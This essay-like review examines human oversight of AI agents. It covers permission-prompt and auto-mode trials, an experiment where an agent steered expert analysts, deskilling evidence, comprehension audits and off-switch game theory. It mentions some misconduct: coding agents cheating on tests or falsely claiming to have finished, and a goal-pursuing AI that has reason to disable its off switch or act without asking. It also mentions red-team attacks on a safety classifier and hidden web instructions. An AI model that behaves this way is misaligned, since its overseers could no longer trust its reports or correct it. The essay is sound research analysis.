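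Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier program reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

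The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that auto mode missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%, even though their mistakes were largely independent of auto mode's. The correlation was about 0.09, far lower than the 0.41 between people and models in Shi and colleagues' data. A reviewer with equally independent judgement who caught 70% of the dangerous commands would have reduced the share missed to between 3% and 5%, depending on how far the low correlation held up.

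The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, and so could growing trust in an agent that had not yet asked for anything dangerous. Neither is the main problem, because even early on the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Most of them presumably started out ready to click through permission prompts.

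The trial is strong evidence about attention because the commands were clearly dangerous, and a tester who read one carefully should easily have recognised the danger. It is weaker evidence about professional engineers, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. It provides no evidence about false alarms, because Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode would have blocked. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to welcome the result, and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

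Data from real use are consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Actions that did serious damage without an explicit request from the user appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and in how careful they were.

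### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Unlike a permission prompt, much expert work has no single right answer, and an analyst often has to choose between equally defensible methods. People commonly assume that experts who use agents "still make the decisions that matter", in the words of Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of that assumption.

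*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study of 50 people experienced in causal analysis, the use of data to estimate what effect something had. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The task involved five choices: how to measure success (crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost), which of two comparison methods to use, which farms to include, how to weight them, and whether to recommend expanding or ending the programme.

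For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. None of the participants knew or guessed this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

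On the four analytical choices, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many may have had no view of their own. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

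The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The four earlier coin flips had more influence than this suggests, because an agent that influences which farms to count and how to measure success also influences the results. Someone who knew only those four flips could have predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysis was exploratory and included only 50 people, so the exact figure may not hold up.

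The participants' own accounts revealed little of this. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents, in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The price swayed these experienced professionals as much as it swayed students. The students admitted it, but the professionals mostly insisted they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement.

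The trial does not show that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were always defensible. They knew the methods but were new to farming, and for someone with no strong preference, taking the agent's suggestion was a reasonable way to save time. The trial is therefore poor evidence of automation bias in the usual sense, in which a person accepts a wrong recommendation. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for errors would find nothing wrong with the result.

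The analysts failed to supply their own judgement. That matters more outside the trial, where no coin flip balances the agents' preferences. When Herdagdelen and colleagues gave the agent no instructions about which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts at different organisations who used this agent could therefore submit similar recommendations, and a reader of them all might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

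The trial has important limits. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which an ordinary agent does not, and all participants worked on the same invented data. About a third of them had worked as analysts for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after 17 participants had started. These limits are unlikely to explain away a gap as large as 86% against 50%, but the gap could be quite different for experts who work in their own field and have to bear the consequences of their decisions.

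### When faults become rarer

If reviewers pay less attention to better systems, an improved agent could in principle cause more harm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 5% of them faulty, and a reviewer misses 20% of the faults. The developer then releases a version with a fault rate of 0.5%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a fault, misses 70% of them. Over the same number of actions, missed faults still fall from 100 to 35, because the fault rate fell by a larger factor than the miss rate rose.

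| | Earlier agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 500 | 50 |
| Faults the reviewer catches | 400 | 15 |
| Faults nobody detects | 100 | 35 |
| Actions reviewed for each fault caught | 25 | 667 |

The improved agent is the better one to use even with a much worse reviewer, because undetected faults still fall by 65%. The reviewer's reduced attention accounts for 25 of the 35 faults that still get through, since only 10 would have got through at her old miss rate. Even if she had stopped looking altogether, 50 faults would have got through, half as many as before.

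This outcome is acceptable when faults are minor, easy to reverse and roughly as serious as they used to be. If a shopping agent orders running shoes in the wrong size, the buyer can return them, and nobody needs to read 667 orders to prevent one such mistake. At 30 seconds per review, catching one fault used to take the reviewer about 12 minutes and now takes more than five and a half hours, and that time may well be better spent elsewhere.

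Fewer undetected faults can still do more total damage if the remaining ones are worse. An agent may stop making small, obvious errors first and keep making subtle or destructive ones. Total damage rises if the average undetected fault does more than about 2.9 times as much damage as before. It also rises if the improvement encourages a company to run the agent more than 2.9 times as often, which is plausible given how quickly agents' working hours have been growing.

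The gain also depends on the fault rate staying low. Suppose a bad update, or malicious instructions that an attacker hid in a web page the agent reads, pushes the fault rate back up to 5%. If the reviewer still misses 70% of faults, she will let through 350 of the 500, compared with 100 under her old habits. She might become more careful after the first few serious failures, but some damage would already be done.

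Managers see only the faults that somebody catches. In this example, reported faults fall by 96%, from 400 to 15, while undetected faults fall by 65%. A manager who relied on the reports would overestimate how much safer the process had become, and might reduce the checking further.

### Removing the person or changing her task

Anthropic responded to the evidence from Claude Code by taking people out of most approvals. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Cat Wu, a leader of Claude Code, had already defended the approach at a conference. The software developer Simon Willison quotes her on his blog as saying that, on the main categories of risk, the dangers are "far lower than the average human reviewer".

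Her comparison is fair for clearly dangerous commands, but concluding that the person should go requires further premises. One is that the automated check will keep working on faults its developers did not anticipate, and there is some evidence for this. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and others Anthropic never saw. This is encouraging, though people had to find the weaknesses first. The classifier may also share some of the agent's blind spots, because it is a model too.

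The argument for removal also depends on the assumption that the person contributed only detection. A user who has to approve a command can refuse it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having changed her mind about the task. Auto mode preserves a little of this control by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

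Mitchell and colleagues draw a different conclusion from much the same problem. In their view, people oversee agents badly largely because developers have given them an impossible job, and constant use of agents weakens the abilities the job requires. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They would redesign the task around what people can do.

Several of their proposals address the mechanisms described above. A person could record her own view before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's opinion doesn't become her starting point. This would have been a natural remedy in the analysts' trial. An agent could reduce interruptions by finishing a logical unit of work and presenting all its changes together. Organisations could rotate reviewers, give them breaks, stop rewarding them for volume, and make sure that whoever approves an output doesn't benefit from approving it.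 Developers could also decide in advance which actions need a person.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations from the agent, the more obvious remedy, would be enough. An explanation can be wrong, and it can persuade the reviewer instead of helping her think. Some analysts repeated the agent's arguments almost word for word, which gives some support to this doubt.

They also reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. In Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users approve less in advance and interrupt more, which could be a sign that some are already adapting.

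The case for changing the task depends on people paying attention when the task is better. The flight simulator provides some support, since participants watched well when they had nothing else to do. Anthropic's Claude Code provides a more recent comparison. In its Plan Mode, the agent sets out everything it intends to do, and the user can edit or reject the plan before it begins. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

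They clearly engage with plans more, but the figure doesn't show that they catch more faults. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design. An agent may also depart from a sound plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly assumed that an agent would do what its plan said. Anthropic's trial would have been more informative if another group of testers had reviewed plans or batches of changes with a dangerous step hidden among them.

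Keeping reviewers attentive also depends on a company's willingness to spend working time on breaks, rotation and separate reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. A company that accepts their diagnosis but doesn't make these changes will still have a tired person approving the AI's work.

A reviewer who approves work without watching closely could do harm beyond the faults she misses. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and may use it in training. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but have not measured it. If it occurs, developers would have reason to improve human approvals or stop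 counting them as evidence of quality, even if the faults that slip through today are harmless.

One of their proposals would help to settle which conclusion fits a particular job. A company can plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer finds them. Anthropic did essentially this with the altered prompts in its trial, without running anything dangerous. If the company in the earlier example planted 200 harmless faults among its 10,000 actions, the reviewer would encounter a fault about once in 40 actions instead of once in 200, which would give her more reason to look. The company would also learn her miss rate to within about six percentage points, which it could not do from the faults she reports. If she still missed 70% after the company improved her task, it would have good grounds to stop relying on her as a check. Mitchell and colleagues warn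 that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who feared for their jobs might then concentrate on spotting the planted faults, which need not resemble the real ones.

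## Understanding that comes from doing the work

A reviewer may read every line an agent writes and still miss a fault because she doesn't know enough to recognise it. A break or a better task can sometimes restore her attention, but missing knowledge may take years to build. Automation might itself cause this problem, according to an argument with four steps:

1. Overseeing a system well takes skill and knowledge of that system.
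2. People gain these partly by doing the work themselves.
3. Automation takes over that work.
4. Each saving in human work today therefore reduces people's ability to oversee the system later.

The word "partly" allows for other ways of learning, such as asking an AI for explanations. Hochstein gives a reason to doubt the third step. He draws on cognitive systems engineering, a field that has studied automation in safety-critical work since the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. An engineer who directs ten agents still learns, for instance, which instructions they misread. But this may not teach her to find a subtle fault in a program, so the argument needs only the narrower claim that automation removes the kind of practice that oversight depends on.

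Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. An engineer who has debugged programs for ten years may get worse at it after a year of leaving it to agents, but she can probably recover with practice. A graduate who starts with agents may never learn to debug, and her employer might not notice until the experienced engineers have left.

### Endoscopists after routine AI use

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the exam. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at how well doctors did without this help once they were used to it.

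*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study counted only colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was observational, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

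A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
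| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies measured different things. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

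Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That is more reassuring for hospitals than for AI companies, whose engineers have no plans to stop using agents. An engineer who has to catch a fault on her own during a week of delegating is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Over so long a period, though, growing experience could have hidden a decline.

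### Programmers learning a new tool

The evidence on acquiring a skill is stronger because it includes a randomised trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half of the 52, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

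The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% difference (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). They were not significantly faster on average, though all of them finished and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The score gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. If so, people who used the assistant missed experience that would have helped them find faults in its code.

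The researchers also sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
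| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Anthropic, which supported the research, stresses that using AI did not guarantee a low score. The table is consistent with this, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came right after the tasks, and the people who had used AI might have caught up after a month of working with Trio. But the assistant was a chatbot that people had to question, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less thought from their users.

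*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. Participants worked alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. The people who asked may have been struggling already, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised trial.

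Experience at work can look different. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Many said they had learned new skills with AI. The survey asked what AI had newly made possible, which encourages positive answers, and it did not test the developers' skills. Both findings can be true, since someone may learn a little about many new subjects while learning less about each than she would have without AI.

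It is hard to tell from finished work which programmers are learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao points out that a programmer who uses AI to practise more can submit the same work as one who uses it to avoid practising. In-person contests without AI appear to distinguish the two. Employers have the same problem on a larger scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use reveal far more about how people apply existing skills than about whether they are forming new ones. It does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale.

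### What researchers learn from raw data

Much of the knowledge needed in AI development is about how particular systems behave, and some of it comes from looking at raw data. For example, Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of a pilot study and saw participants scrolling between quiz questions to work out the answers, so they split the quiz into separate pages. In the main study, they annotated 51 recordings by hand and found that some participants had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which helped explain why AI had saved so little time. They would not have found either problem from the scores alone.

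Labelling data can teach a researcher where her instructions go wrong. A researcher who labelled fifty pairs under Anthropic's old instruction to choose the more harmless answer would probably have noticed that she kept choosing evasive ones. With only a chart of rising harmlessness scores, she might have concluded that training was going well. These cases show how people find faults that nobody had thought to measure, but they don't show that researchers who read raw data catch more faults overall.

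Some researchers have largely stopped reading the code their models write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague recalled that people were still reading the code only one or one and a half model generations earlier.

### Fewer junior engineers

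Companies may also be training fewer of the people who would oversee later systems. At Anthropic, the junior share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026 among technical hires, and from 21% to 14% among technical staff. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise.

These are shares of a fast-growing total. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that the company tripled in size and hires more technical staff than before. If its technical departments also tripled, they employ about twice as many junior people as before. The junior share may have fallen partly because a company growing that fast wants people who need little training, but AI is probably also a cause. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had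 hired fewer people because of AI, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark prefers experienced staff because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. But many of these researchers presumably developed their intuition in such teams. One company can avoid the problem by hiring people trained elsewhere, but that stops working if every company does it.

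Junior staff who do get hired may learn less from their seniors. One senior engineer at Anthropic, quoted by Deseret News (2025), said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". The engineer acknowledged that AI often answers faster and better. But a senior colleague who hears fewer questions has less chance to notice what a junior one has misunderstood. None of this shows that oversight at Anthropic has got worse, though if having fewer junior staff does cause harm, the harm may take years to appear.

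### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe the overall effect. It says that people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper also distinguishes the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, because a company with capable reviewers may choose not to use them.

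Automation can narrow the gap. It can free researchers from routine work, giving them more time to check results, and agents leave detailed logs that are easier to audit than a person's memory. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would be unlikely to accept, and better agents may make fewer mistakes. But automation can also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review and may use methods that are hard for people to follow. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from working on a system directly. If AI progress speeds up, each decision may also have larger consequences.

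The gap can therefore widen even as people get better at oversight. Suppose a team needs 100 hours of review a week and does 80. Agents then triple the work to review, while new tools let the team do the equivalent of 160 hours. The team now does twice as much review, but the gap has grown from 20 hours to 140.

Data from open-source AI projects suggest that this may be happening. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations and found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in comments per line gives a total number of comments close to the earlier one. Reviewers may therefore be giving about as much attention as before, but to almost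 three times as much code. The calculation is rough, and cleaner code might also need fewer comments.

### Comprehension audits

Comments are a poor measure of understanding, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing it directly. Their *comprehension audit*, published in October 2026, resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors with expert knowledge spend an extended period inside the company. They choose a piece of work to audit, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained, either at random or because something suggests that nobody looked at it closely.
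2. They study the work before telling the team responsible for it. The team then gets too little notice to cram.
3. The people who directed the work and accepted its results answer questions for up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
4. They have to show a thorough grasp of the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They also need to be familiar with the findings and the analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.
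5. The auditors grade the team as a whole, so each important question needs only one person who can answer it. They look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile. The company may not discipline individuals for failing, since frightened employees would have more reason to cheat.

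Auditors don't have to examine everything to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every failure they meet, which nobody has tested.

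Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, not counting the work of giving auditors access and training them. This would be a small expense for a large AI company, though few outsiders have the expertise to do the audits. The greater burden would probably be on people's ordinary work. An engineer who might have to explain any of her projects next week has to spend time understanding all of them, and may have to run fewer agents. A failed audit could also delay a valuable release. Companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to weaken the standard, so Bodkin and colleagues want regulators to eventually require audits by accredited outsiders.

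Audits have other weaknesses. An engineer may be able to explain a design fluently but not spot a fault in it. If every team in the pilot passed, the auditors could not tell whether the staff understood their work well or the test was too easy. Audits also do not provide the practice that builds skill, though they would give companies a reason to provide it.

### Why compilers are different

A sceptic could reply that people have given up this kind of knowledge before without harm. Early programmers wrote instructions close to those the processor carries out. Programmers today write in languages such as Python, and other software, often a compiler, translates their code into processor instructions. Few of them could read the result, but they still control their programs. Chan and colleagues use the same comparison to show how automation might improve oversight, since these languages let people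 write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

This is a serious objection to the argument's first step. An overseer doesn't need to understand a layer of a system if she controls it reliably from the layer above, and insisting that she understand every layer would waste her time.

Compilers meet that condition because they follow a fixed specification. The programmer's code determines what the program should do, and the compiler can choose only how to do it. Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare, though they can cause subtle problems. A compiler that can't translate a program stops and reports an error, whereas coding agents given impossible tasks have sometimes cheated on the tests or claimed to have finished.

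An instruction to an agent leaves much more undecided than source code does. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that removes duplicate entries from a set of training data. Her request doesn't specify whether two texts that differ by one word are duplicates, which copy to keep, or what to do with a file that can't be read, so the agent has to decide. The agent's code is the first complete description of what the program will do. If she stops reading it, she gives up more than a programmer who stops reading machine code, because the programmer still has the source code he wrote.

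When the product is itself a model, an engineer could understand every line of the training program and still not know how the model will answer a difficult question. Bodkin and colleagues quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who write that such behaviour is "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)". The engineer has to learn how the model behaves largely by testing it and reading what it writes.

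The comparison with compilers holds better for some tasks than for others. If an agent translates a program into another language, the old version defines what the new one should do, so a team that can compare the two thoroughly has less need to read the new code. Better tests and more precise specifications would extend this to more tasks. Compilers still depend on a few specialists who understand machine code and can investigate failures. An AI company could likewise let most of its engineers stop reading agents' code, as long as it kept some in practice and trained their replacements.

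## What a human veto is worth

An attentive reviewer who understands the work still needs the power to stop a harmful action. Researchers have tried to calculate what that power is worth, starting with a narrower question about AI systems that pursue goals. A system can rarely achieve its goal after someone switches it off, so a capable one might have a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

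### The off-switch game

Their game has one person, one robot and one action that the robot might take. Let U be the value of the action to the person, positive if it helps her and negative if it harms her. The robot's goal is to benefit her, but it is unsure of U because she can't write down everything she wants. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and give her no chance to intervene, which yields U.
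- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose she knows U and always decides correctly. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The average of this over everything the robot considers possible is E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can only choose whichever of acting and switching off looks better on average, which yields max(E[U], 0). The difference is what her veto adds:

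value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can never be negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. She stops the robot only when the action would have harmed her, so a robot whose goal is to benefit her loses nothing when she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

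The value falls to zero when the robot is certain. If U is definitely 10, both terms equal 10, and if it is definitely −100, both equal 0. The same is true if the robot knows only whether the action helps or harms, and not the exact figure. It then has no reason to prefer either waiting or deciding alone, so a small drawback to asking or a small doubt about her judgement is enough to make it decide without her.

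Her decision also has to depend on U. If she presses the switch at random or approves everything, the robot learns nothing from her answer and does no better by waiting than by following its own best guess, so the theorem doesn't support oversight that consists of automatic approval.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Acting at once yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 on average. A perfect reviewer blocks the bad cases and allows the rest, which yields 9.5, so her veto is worth 5.

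If she misses a share m of the bad cases, the average result is 9.5 − 5m and her veto is worth 5 × (1 − m). That is also the highest price at which asking her still pays:

| Reviewer | Average result before the cost of asking | Highest cost at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | – |
| Perfect | 9.5 | 5 |
| Misses 20% of bad cases | 8.5 | 4 |
| Misses 86% of bad cases | 5.2 | 0.7 |

The miss rate in the last row is close to that of the testers in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts. If the units are minutes of work saved or lost, a perfect reviewer's check is worth up to five minutes per request, but a check by a reviewer like those testers is worth only up to 42 seconds. A glance at a prompt takes less than 42 seconds, so even a very poor check can be worth making.

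False alarms reduce the value of a veto by 9.5 × f, where f is the share of good actions blocked. The reviewer who misses 86% of bad actions does more harm than good if she also blocks more than about 7% of good ones, while the one who misses 20% could block up to 42% before doing net harm.

The result also depends on what the agent would do without a reviewer. If a bad outcome loses 300 instead of 100, acting without review yields −5.5 on average, so the company should leave the agent off. With a perfect reviewer the average rises to 9.5, and with one who misses 20% of bad cases it is 6.5, so the agent is worth running in both cases. With the reviewer who misses 86%, the average is −3.4, and the company should still leave it off. A company can easily make the mistake of running it anyway if it treats having a reviewer as permission to run something it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

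### Human error and misplaced certainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allowed for human error, using the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car's decisions would be more reliable than the toddler's, so it would be irresponsible to give her an off switch.

They modelled a fallible person as someone who allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random decisions. If β is 5, she allows an action worth −1 about 45% of the time, but almost never allows one worth −100. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when:

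|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With σ at 10 and β at 5, the limit is 10, so the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth 8 and acts if it expects 12. If the robot becomes more confident and σ falls to 5, the limit drops to 2.5, so it also acts when it expects 8.

This model of error is generous to people because it makes mistakes likely only when little is at stake and assumes that nobody allows more than half of the harmful actions of a given size. It doesn't fit the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) avoids this restriction by working out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

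A harder problem is that the agent calculates the value of waiting from its own beliefs. Suppose the agent in the worked example thinks the chance of harm is 0.1%, when it is really 5%. It will value a perfect veto at 0.1 instead of 5, and will act alone if the downside of asking is greater than 0.1. A wrongly confident agent therefore has little reason to offer a veto, even though the veto would be worth a great deal. Making agents as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because an agent with no idea what people want can't identify anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this trade-off gets worse as the agent has more actions to choose from.

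Other researchers would rather not rely on the agent's uncertainty. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Carey's reply to the off-switch game. Carey argues that a system's obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, instead of a whole set of beliefs about human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority, including deferring to people and keeping the off switch accessible, with the task last. Such an agent would defer even when it was certain it was right. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent breaks a safety rule, even if it has learned each goal slightly wrong. Developers would still have to train an agent to have those goals in that order.

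### Many questions instead of one

The original game lasts for one round, and the person's answer is free. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows how easily the result changes without these assumptions. ("Corrigible" describes a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, and CIRL is the family of games to which the off-switch game belongs.)

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. In a one-round game, the robot would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the second action in the next, because that action might be useful. Letting the person give a third reply, "wait", largely solves this problem, because "switch off" then means that the person wants neither action.

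People are also more likely to make mistakes when the robot proposes long plans, which are hard to evaluate. It could ask about one small step at a time instead, but then the interruptions add up. The essay imagines a household robot that checks before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. This robot would rarely do anything unwelcome, but it would ask so often that nobody would want it. The best policy is to ask about only some actions, so the robot will sometimes act without permission. The essay describes the way its imagined robots fail as somewhat reassuring, since they mostly pause or look for more information and rarely go ahead with an action that the person has just rejected.

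Agrawal and colleagues found that two agents that would each wait for approval when acting alone may not wait when acting together. Waiting alone guarantees waiting together if the combined effect of their actions is the sum of the separate effects, but not in several cases where the actions interact. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore overestimate how readily they will defer as a team.

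### When each side knows something the other does not

The theorem's most important assumption may be that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a perfectly rational person's veto can make things worse.

In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is of the older or the newer type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

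| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always runs the code, the average is 0.5. If it always waits for her approval, she has to decide without knowing whether the code is older or newer. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The average over all four cases is then 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run older code at once and ask only about newer code. She can then infer from the question that the code is new, refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1.75. Requiring her approval every time would lower the average to 1, because she could no longer infer from being asked that the code is new.

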